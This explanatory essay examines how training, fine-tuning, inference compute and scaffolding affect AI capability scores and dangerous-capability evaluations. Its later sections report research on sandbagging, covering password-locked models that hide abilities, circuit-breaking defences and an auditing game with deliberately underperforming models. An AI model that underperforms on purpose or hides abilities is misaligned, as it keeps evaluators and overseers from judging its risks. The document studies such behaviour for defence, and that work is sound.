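# Time and opportunity cost in measuring AI capability

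## What a capability score leaves out

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers, government institutes and independent laboratories run such tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually publish the result as one number, such as the share of problems solved or the length of job the system can finish. That number depends on the model and on how much somebody spent on training it, on computation during the test and on the labour of setting the test up, but published scores often omit these amounts. Capability should therefore be defined as what a system can do on a kind of task, given stated resources for learning and for working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, similarly defines capabilities in its glossary as what a system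 can do "in specific conditions".

### From training run to agent

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developer first pre-trains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the model predicts the text badly. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. Some fine-tuning gives the model good answers to imitate, and some rewards it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct sum.

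Inference is the use of a trained model, and inference compute is the computation the model uses while it works on a task. Every token takes some compute, so people usually measure a model's work in tokens. Recent models write out many tokens of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers used to rely mainly on larger training runs for progress, but they now get a good part of it from this extra reasoning.

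To do more than write text, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. If the task is to repair a faulty program, the scaffold passes the task description to the model, and the model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt. A model running in such a loop is an agent, and the full record of one attempt is a trajectory.

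### Why a score can decide a release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of marking them. SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, consists of real bugs in software projects, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many academic fields. A dangerous-capability evaluation has the narrower purpose of finding out whether a model could help a threat actor cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or by guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. A threat actor is a person, group or state that might misuse the model. Evaluators describe threat actors by their money, skill, time and access.

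Developers want to know whether a model is dangerous before they release it, because afterwards the harm may already have happened. But putting the heaviest safeguards on every model would be expensive and would shut out legitimate users. Many large developers have adopted if-then commitments, under which they apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's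 *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which also describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in preparation. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments. Ruling out a capability means making a claim about the most a model might do, while a test only records what the model did under one set of conditions. The gap between the two is due in good part to resources.

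### Two students and a chess board

Ana and Ben are equally able students who have never played chess. Ana spends a year studying chess while Ben studies Russian. They then play a match, and Ana wins every game. Anyone picking a chess team for next week should choose Ana, but her wins are no evidence that she is abler than Ben, and they are a poor guide to how well he would play after a year of study. Ana's year of chess also meant that she didn't learn Russian. Economists call this opportunity cost: the best alternative given up when time or another scarce resource is put to one use. An AI developer's scarce resources include data and computation, and a training run that emphasizes programming leaves less of both for chemistry.

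In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet used chess to explain why people misread the scores of machines. A person who plays well must have learned the game using general faculties that also help them learn other things, so an observer can infer general ability from the skill. The inference fails for a chess program because much of the intelligence behind its play came from the researchers who wrote it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had treated the issue as one of time scale, asking whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They attributed immediate success to experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about people, since whoever has the most skills may just have had more time to acquire them.

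Evaluators of dangerous capabilities do not need to settle what intelligence is, so for them the useful part of the argument is the question about Ben. A threat actor who obtains a model may train it further, run it for longer or build better tools around it. Evaluators want to know how the model would perform after that investment, and they cannot tell from a single day's test result like Ben's.

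### Where resources enter a measurement

Resources affect a capability score at four points, beginning with training. The training data largely determine what a model can do straight away, and outsiders seldom know much about them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies limit what they disclose about their datasets, and most do not track or disclose whether those datasets include benchmark questions.

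Before the test, an evaluator may fine-tune the model on the kind of task being tested. This is like Ben's year of chess, but shorter, and it can require little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. If the evaluator skips this step, the score measures what the model can do without that extra training.

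A model uses inference compute during a test, and the amount it is allowed can greatly affect its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), likens giving a model a modest token budget and a single chance to submit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The usual measure here is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when the evaluators raised its budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

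Evaluators also spend their own time on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance a model can give through prompts, tools, scaffolding, more compute or fine-tuning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it. Builders of leading scaffolds often work knowledge of the benchmark into them, with separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and retrying. The gap doesn't measure labour alone, because the best scaffolds also tend to give the model more tools or more inference compute.

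Evaluators often report a human score beside the model's, and that score has the same hidden variables. It depends on the person's schooling and experience, whether they have practised this type of problem, how many hours they work, and how well the organisers explained the task. The hours alone can determine whether an agent counts as "better than a human expert". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that on one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents since replaced by newer ones did better than humans at two-hour tasks and worse at eight-hour ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, adds in a 2026 note on capability metrics that a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, so ideally the organisers tell both humans and agents their budget and the scoring rule in advance.

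### Capability as a curve

The same note from METR defines performance as a function s(x), where s is the score an agent or a person reaches after spending x in tokens, money or time. The graph of this function is a score curve, and the agent and the human each have their own. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two achieve the same improvement. Ideally x counts everything spent, including on any experiments the agent runs.

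Strictly, x should be a list with an entry for each of the four resources, but evaluators usually vary only the number of tokens the model uses during the test and hold the rest fixed. Using more tokens then moves the model along its curve, while changing the training set, fine-tuning the model or improving the scaffold gives it a new curve.

McFadyen and colleagues build their curves from trajectories. For each attempt, they record the token count at which the agent first reached its final credited score. They count the attempt as zero before that point and as the credited score from then on, and average over all attempts to get the curve. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task, succeeding after 200,000 tokens in one, 900,000 in another and 6 million in a third, and failing in the fourth. The curve steps up to 25% at 200,000 tokens, 50% at 900,000 and 75% at 6 million. An evaluator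 who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would report 50%, which is correct for that budget, but readers couldn't tell from that figure that a third attempt would have succeeded at 6 million.

A single score of 50% doesn't show whether performance had reached a plateau, where more spending brings almost no further gain, or was still rising when the test stopped. It also doesn't show whether rankings change with the budget. A model that leads at 100,000 tokens may trail at 10 million, much as the humans and agents changed places between two hours and eight. METR sees little problem with single scores when performance reliably levels off at fairly low spending. When performance keeps rising at high spending, a single score is not enough.

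Real curves come in several shapes. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by about 0.3 points. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems tested on four benchmarks all kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains eventually shrank. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two fairly small reasoning models did best on 60 competition mathematics problems at about 12,000 tokens and lost accuracy beyond that.

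Part of this last difference comes from how the curves are scored. A cumulative curve like the one in the worked example can never fall, because the agent keeps credit for any correct answer it has submitted. The falling curve shows accuracy measured separately at each of 32 budgets, so it can drop when longer reasoning ends in a worse answer.

### Too low and too high

Under-elicitation means testing a model with so little effort or compute that the score understates what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws known as buffer overflows. A team called Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt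 and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because a failure may reflect a lack of effort by the evaluators, who have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete.

The opposite error comes from help that the model would not have in real use. The plainest example is data contamination, in which the model was trained on the test questions, as if Ana had studied the match positions the night before. The score then partly measures memory. The problem is older than language models. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. *On the Measure of Intelligence* treats it as an early instance of a general problem, in which developers who can see the tasks solve them in the abstract and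 write the solution into the program. Designers of human intelligence tests assume that nobody has practised, which doesn't hold for machines because their developers fully expect to practise.

Oracle feedback, which tells the model during the test whether each submitted answer is correct, can also inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. Whether the larger gain overstates capability depends on the use. The feedback is realistic for a hacker testing an exploit, who sees at once whether it works, but a scientist with an unanswered question has no answer key. Even without feedback, the study credited an attempt if any of its submissions was right. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, which is arguably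 closer to ordinary use, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

One score can suffer from both errors. A model may have seen some of the questions in training and still have run out of tokens on the hard ones, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. This also helps reconcile two warnings that sound contradictory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in everyday work, while Barnett and Thiergart fear that they miss dangerous abilities. An agent that does poorly at a messy office job may still do very well at a narrow attack if a determined expert spends months on the scaffold. The two errors also have different consequences for a release decision. A developer who overestimates a model adds unnecessary safeguards and can remove them later, but one who underestimates it may release it without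 the safeguards it needed, and cannot recall it once the weights are published.

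## What the system spent its training on

Training is the earliest of the resources behind a score, and the hardest for an outsider to see. Ana beat Ben at chess because she had spent a year on it. Training could also explain why one model beats another at programming or chemistry, or why one has a wider range of skills. A system with ten middling skills and one with a single superb skill may be equally good learners that divided their training time differently.

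### One learner, two histories

Suppose a learner has 100 units of time, and its level in a skill after t units of practice is 1 − exp(−t/10), which rises quickly from 0 and then flattens out towards 1. If the learner divides its time evenly over ten skills, each gets 10 units and reaches 0.63. If it instead spends 50 units on programming and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, programming reaches 0.99. The others get about 5.6 units each and reach 0.43, so the mean over all ten falls to 0.48.

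The specialist scores 0.99 on a programming test and 0.48 on a test of all ten skills, while the same learner with the other training history scores 0.63 on both. Both tests are accurate, though they rank the two histories differently. The specialist's fiftieth unit of programming raised its level by less than 0.001, and the opportunity cost was the gain of more than 0.05 that the unit would have produced on any neglected skill.

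Evaluators can ask three separate questions about this learner:

- What can it do now? In chemistry, say, the specialist is at 0.43 and the generalist at 0.63.
- What could it do after a little more training? Ten more units of chemistry take the specialist to 0.79 and the generalist to 0.86, which closes nearly two-thirds of the gap.
- How efficiently does it learn? The 10 in the formula sets the speed of learning, and it is the same in both histories.

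A test on a single day measures only present skill, and its result can be misleading about learning efficiency. A learner half as fast, with 20 in the formula instead of 10, reaches 0.92 in programming after 50 units of training and outscores the faster learner that spent only 10 units on it. For dangerous capabilities, as with Ben, what the system could do with further training usually matters most.

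The example assumes that practice at one skill does nothing for the others. Real skills overlap, since somebody who learns algebra has a head start in physics. Suppose that each unit spent on one skill also counts as a tenth of a unit towards every other skill:

| How the learner spent its time | Programming | Each other skill | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, no transfer | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
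| Half on programming, no transfer | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Evenly, one-tenth transfer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Half on programming, one-tenth transfer | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The two tests still put different systems ahead, but by much smaller margins. If the skills transferred completely, the test results would not distinguish the two training histories. How much a training history distorts a comparison therefore depends on how much the skills have in common, which evaluators have to find out by experiment.

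### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet objects to skill scores because developers can give a system any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He wants to measure efficiency directly, and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the test differs from the training.

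To make this exact, he uses algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. For any task, consider the shortest program that performs it to a required standard, and call that program the solution. The three terms are then fractions of the solution's length:

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before it starts training on the task.
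- Experience is the share that the training data supply, added up step by step. Irrelevant data count for nothing, and neither do repetitions once the system has absorbed them.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing from the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also passes the test. (Chollet's prose calls this the share "explained" by training, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which is what his argument needs.)

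In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × skill reached × expected value of (generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The expectation is over possible courses of training, and a course that fails to bring the system to the required skill contributes nothing. If one system needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, it scores half as much. The specialist and the generalist above get the same score because the measure describes the learner, not the particular training it went through.

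Nobody can calculate this number for a real model, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a piece of data. Chollet's measure also counts only information, which leaves out most of the resources that concern an evaluator. He lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that a later definition might include. A system that took a week in a data centre to learn a rule from three examples would score the same as one that learned it from those examples in a second.

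### ARC-AGI and the anytime test

Chollet's practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. A task in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The small number of examples limits experience within the task. To keep priors roughly equal between people and machines, the tasks draw only on knowledge that some developmental psychologists think humans are born with: that objects persist and move as wholes, that agents pursue goals, and some basic ideas about number and geometry. The tasks don't require language or learned symbols such as arrows.

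The current version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, compares the number of actions the solver takes with a human baseline, so unnecessary actions lower the score. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, gives its score as 99.9%. On the same page, Greg Kamradt of the foundation says that Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, and that it had become more efficient at learning to handle unfamiliar environments.

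Critics dispute what the score proves. MindStudio, a software vendor, says Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. Using the adapter is fair if the shipped product works that way, but it may account for some of the apparent jump between models. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team has itself cautioned that a saturated benchmark does not prove general intelligence.

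ARC-AGI controls what a solver can learn during the test, but its score doesn't account for what the developer did beforehand. If Astra practised on thousands of similar puzzles, that practice belongs in the denominator of Chollet's own formula. The result is good evidence that the model now explores new environments about as efficiently as people do, but much weaker evidence that it acquired this ability from little experience.

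Other researchers object to the human priors themselves. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) required that a test favour no particular kind of system, whether human, animal or machine. Chollet replies that evaluators can only assess intelligence meaningfully over tasks that matter to humans, so they may as well adopt a human frame of reference openly.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe were also early in building time into the measure. They complained that ordinary psychometric tests are static and rely on a fixed time limit. In their "anytime" test, an agent interacts with a series of environments, each returning an observation and a reward after every action. Their difficulty adapts to the agent's level. An examiner can stop the test at any point and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test is meant to suit very slow and very fast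 systems as well as inept and brilliant ones. To make short tests reliable, the environments have to react immediately, separate good agents from bad ones, and offer balanced expected rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe developed versions that include the agent's speed and versions that ignore it.

This anticipates the score curve by tying a result to an amount of time, but it counts only time during the test. Drawing from a very wide class of environments makes it harder to prepare for any one of them, but it doesn't show the examiner what an agent trained on before the test.

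### Equal training before the test

A more direct way to deal with unequal preparation is to give every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) tried this on models of the period in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a test when choosing training data, for instance by adding exam-style questions. They distinguish this from data contamination and do not regard it as cheating.

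They took 56 pre-trained models and two benchmarks: MMLU, which tests general knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices of this kind. Then they fitted accuracy A to the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the compute used in pre-training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, r is the chance score, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

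Next they fine-tuned every model on the same material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K, and tested them again. The newer models' leads on both benchmarks fell to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. Models with more pre-training compute still scored higher, so the leads didn't shrink simply because every model had reached a maximum score. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some that had scored no better than chance improved by double digits.

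Two further experiments support the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the untouched originals. This recreated the gap, at about 9 and 22 points, and training both groups equally then removed it. They also tested models on ARC Challenge (school-level questions, unrelated to Chollet's ARC) and HellaSwag (common sense). Newer models had no lead on either benchmark under the usual scoring method, which checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by more than 11 points on each.

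So newer models seem to have been better at taking multiple-choice tests, but did not necessarily know more. The effect of practice also transferred to other tests. Practice on the MMLU training material, which came from other benchmarks, equalised the models' scores on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag too.

The correction changed conclusions about progress as well as rankings. On the raw scores, the Qwen 1.5 models were clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing on MMLU. After equal training, all three families improved with compute in much the same way. Without this training, models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² computing operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about a twentieth of that. This is worrying for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because a model that appears to be guessing may need only modest practice to do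 well.

The main follow-up, by two of the same researchers and a colleague, is *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). In their terms, a model's performance is how well it does as released, and its potential is how well it does after standard fine-tuning. They measured both for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, ranked the models on each benchmark, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they agree on half. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

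Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after it. Much of the apparent variety in models' abilities may therefore have come from differences in preparation. Potential is still not the same as learning efficiency. The common factor rose with pre-training compute, so a model can have high potential because its developer used a lot of compute to train it, and Chollet would count that head start against the model.

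The evidence is limited because all 61 models were small, with 14 billion weights or fewer, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The researchers also dropped six candidate benchmarks because of anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. The method may work badly in exactly those cases. Neither study shows that rankings of today's long-running agents would converge in the same way. Zhang and colleagues add that the method can be hard to apply in practice, because many benchmarks no longer come with training data and some commercial providers make fine-tuning difficult.

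### Uneven skill in late 2026

Current models are still uneven, though at a far higher level. They are often called "jagged", a word that Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces to a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick. Some of the unevenness is between subjects. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, which it also calculates by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Which model is ahead depends on the subject, as it did with the two histories above.

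The gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is larger. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch ran a second round with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

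OpenAI found a similar spread within a single occupation. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

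Neither result shows that the division of training was the cause. Monitoring a run may just be easier than writing serving code, or success may be easier to recognise. Epoch's tasks required models to gather context and use tools, so a poor scaffold could also lower the score. Hong and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, but they offer this as one of several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. A proper test would train the same model twice with equal compute and different mixtures of data. The experiment on copies of older models comes closest, but it gave the treated copies extra training rather than moving a fixed amount from one subject to another.

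### What to ask the developer

Researchers who test animals have long had to consider an animal's previous training and its familiarity with the apparatus, as noted in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), which describes a set of animal-cognition tasks for artificial agents. When entrants design their own training, their scores depend on both the learning algorithm and the curriculum. Evaluators of language models also need to know a model's training history. Much of that history now concerns practice environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic marking where a model learns by trial and error.

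The developer should be able to answer these questions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary:

- How much of the training went to the field being tested and to neighbouring fields? Data and compute need separate figures, and so do pre-training and later practice, because a small amount of well-chosen practice can have a large effect.
- Which practice environments did the model use, and how closely do they resemble the test in format, tools and marking? A model can gain a lot from a familiar format without having seen a single test question. If the test is one particular optimisation problem, the developer should say whether the model has trained on that problem.
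- Did benchmark results influence the choice of training data, and which benchmarks? The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly in this way, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists repeated queries to the same held-out test among the routes by which test information reaches a model, along with near-duplicates and items that share a source.
- How did the developer look for overlap, and what did it remove? Searches for identical text miss paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fuller check, in which the developers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A clean result rules out much of the memorisation, but the model may still have practised the type of task.
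- Did the developer leave anything out on purpose, such as biology data from a model with public weights? A low score may then reflect a gap that somebody else could fill.
- Can the evaluator fine-tune the model, or have the developer do it to the evaluator's specification? Scores after no extra examples, 1,000 and 10,000 would show how quickly the model improves. If the developer refuses both this and the training history, the evaluator should report the score as present skill only and make no claim about what the model could learn.

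## How much fine-tuning to allow before the test

Fine-tuning gives a model extra learning time before the test, and the evaluator has to decide how much to allow. Suppose a model's score rises from 20% to 70% after training on a few hundred examples. The examples may have taught the model something new, or they may only have brought out an ability it already had. Similarly, if someone had played chess as a child but didn't recognise the notation, ten minutes of explanation would make them a decent player, but this wouldn't show that people can learn chess in ten minutes.

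Researchers call it eliciting when training brings out an ability the model already has, and teaching when training creates a new one. For dangerous capabilities, the difference affects who can use them. Almost anyone who can fine-tune a model can use an ability that appears after five examples, but if it takes 50,000 expert-written examples, only people who can obtain those examples can use it. However, a model with a hidden ability can get the same score before training as a model without that ability.

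### Counting what the training added

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes to tell the two cases apart by measuring information. The method starts from the probability that a model gives each possible answer. If the correct answer has probability p, telling somebody that answer takes −log₂ p bits, using the model's predictions as a code. An answer with a probability of 25% takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 87% takes 0.2.

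Now fine-tune the model on n examples, one after another. Just before it trains on each example, record what the answer costs under the model as it stands. Add up these costs, then subtract what n new answers would cost under the finished model. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th question and its answer, θᵢ₋₁ denotes the model's weights after the first i − 1 examples, and ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the answer under those weights. θ* denotes the final weights, and L_test is the average number of bits per answer they need on held-out questions. EDL estimates how many bits of generally useful information the model gained from the training data. Memorised answers add nothing to EDL, because they don't reduce the bits needed to encode new answers.

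Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 100 training examples. The first reaches 0.2 bits after four examples. Encoding its training answers takes 4 × 2 + 96 × 0.2 = 27.2 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves an EDL of 7.2 bits. The second improves steadily across all 100 examples and averages 1.1 bits per question, so its EDL is 110 − 20 = 90 bits. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed more than twelve times as much information.

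Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what teaching should look like. In one, a task draws on separate concepts, each example illustrates one of them at random, and the learner can't generalise until it has met them all. This is like collecting a full set of picture cards from random packets. With 50 concepts, it takes 50 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50), or about 225 examples on average, of which the last missing concept takes 50. EDL per example climbs as the learner gets close to a full set, because each further example becomes worth more, and falls once the set is complete, because new examples mostly repeat what the learner knows.

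There is no such climb when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has. Suppose a model can do eight different tasks with a question, and the prompt doesn't specify which one the user wants. If each task would give a different answer, a single example provides the 3 bits of information needed to identify the right one, and later examples add almost nothing.

Experiments on real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to several model families and finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In some cases a single example was enough to elicit it. Donoway and colleagues also describe an intervention in which researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training reduced the information needed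 by a factor of about 10 to 100, which is better evidence than a correlation would be. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) counted weights instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

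The measure's value depends on the training method, so comparisons only make sense when the method stays the same. The theory covers training on example answers but not yet reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training rewards the good ones. A model also learns the required answer format very quickly, which can make the early part of a teaching run look like eliciting. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues suggest scoring only the words that carry the answer.

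The label may not matter much for a release decision, because a threat actor cares how hard the ability is to obtain, regardless of where it came from. This work is mainly useful as a warning about steep early gains. If ten examples produce most of the improvement, the ability is easy to obtain.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Elicitation techniques are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows what such a model could do at its best. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password gave the true level, so they could see how close they came to recovering it without the password.

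The main experiments used models of about 7 billion weights, small even then, on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When the answer was a long piece of text, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single letter does, and is harder to memorise. Training on one subject also tended to unlock performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

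Recovery became unreliable in several situations that an evaluator could easily meet:

- The demonstrations were poor. When they came from Llama 7B, an older model that was often wrong, the locked models outperformed Llama but stayed below their true level however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.
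- The model couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. On the bug explanations, training on the reference answers never reached the level the password gave.
- There were rewards but no demonstrations. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability, but it can only reward a good answer that the model happens to produce. In mathematics, where the locked model was imitating one that could solve very little, it often had almost nothing to work with.
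- The training tasks came from a subject in which the model wasn't hiding anything. This did little for the subjects in which it was.

The locks may also have been unusually weak, since the researchers added most of them by fine-tuning a finished model. On a toy task, small models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small.

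These experiments test only elicitation. The researchers had used the password to confirm that the model already had the ability. One demonstration was enough to elicit it, which shows how little training that can take, but not how much training a model would need to learn something new.

### Comparing the techniques

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques for recovering hidden abilities on the same models. Some models were password-locked, and others also had circuit-breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover the hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed push to a model's internal signals as it runs, failed. On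 code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then overturned part of that conclusion. They set an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, whereas the earlier method had only nudged it. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. On the models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% for Gemma 2 9B. The method worked for code on three specialised coding models, was fragile on a general one, and failed against circuit-breaking. It also needs a few samples of honest behaviour. For the password-locked models, the researchers got these by using the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have in a real case, though they say a few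 honest examples can serve instead.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied four models instructed to underperform. They switched off a small number of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. Switching off the heads whose connections had changed most recovered more of the lost performance than switching off heads at random, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. Using the same information also improved existing prompting and fine-tuning methods.

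All these results depend on how good the artificial locks are. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that success against a model that is trivial to unlock shows only that the lock was weak.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a tougher test. A model sandbags when it performs worse than it could. A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and gave the honest ones odd habits to mislead investigators. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and classified one of the five correctly. It then had another 80 hours when it could train them, and classified two correctly.

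Fine-tuning removed sandbagging much more effectively than these totals suggest. One correct demonstration from the task in question restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Demonstrations from other tasks did not, which agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues had found. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a large gain from fine-tuning doesn't establish that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for measuring capability, since the higher score is the one to report in either case.

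### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

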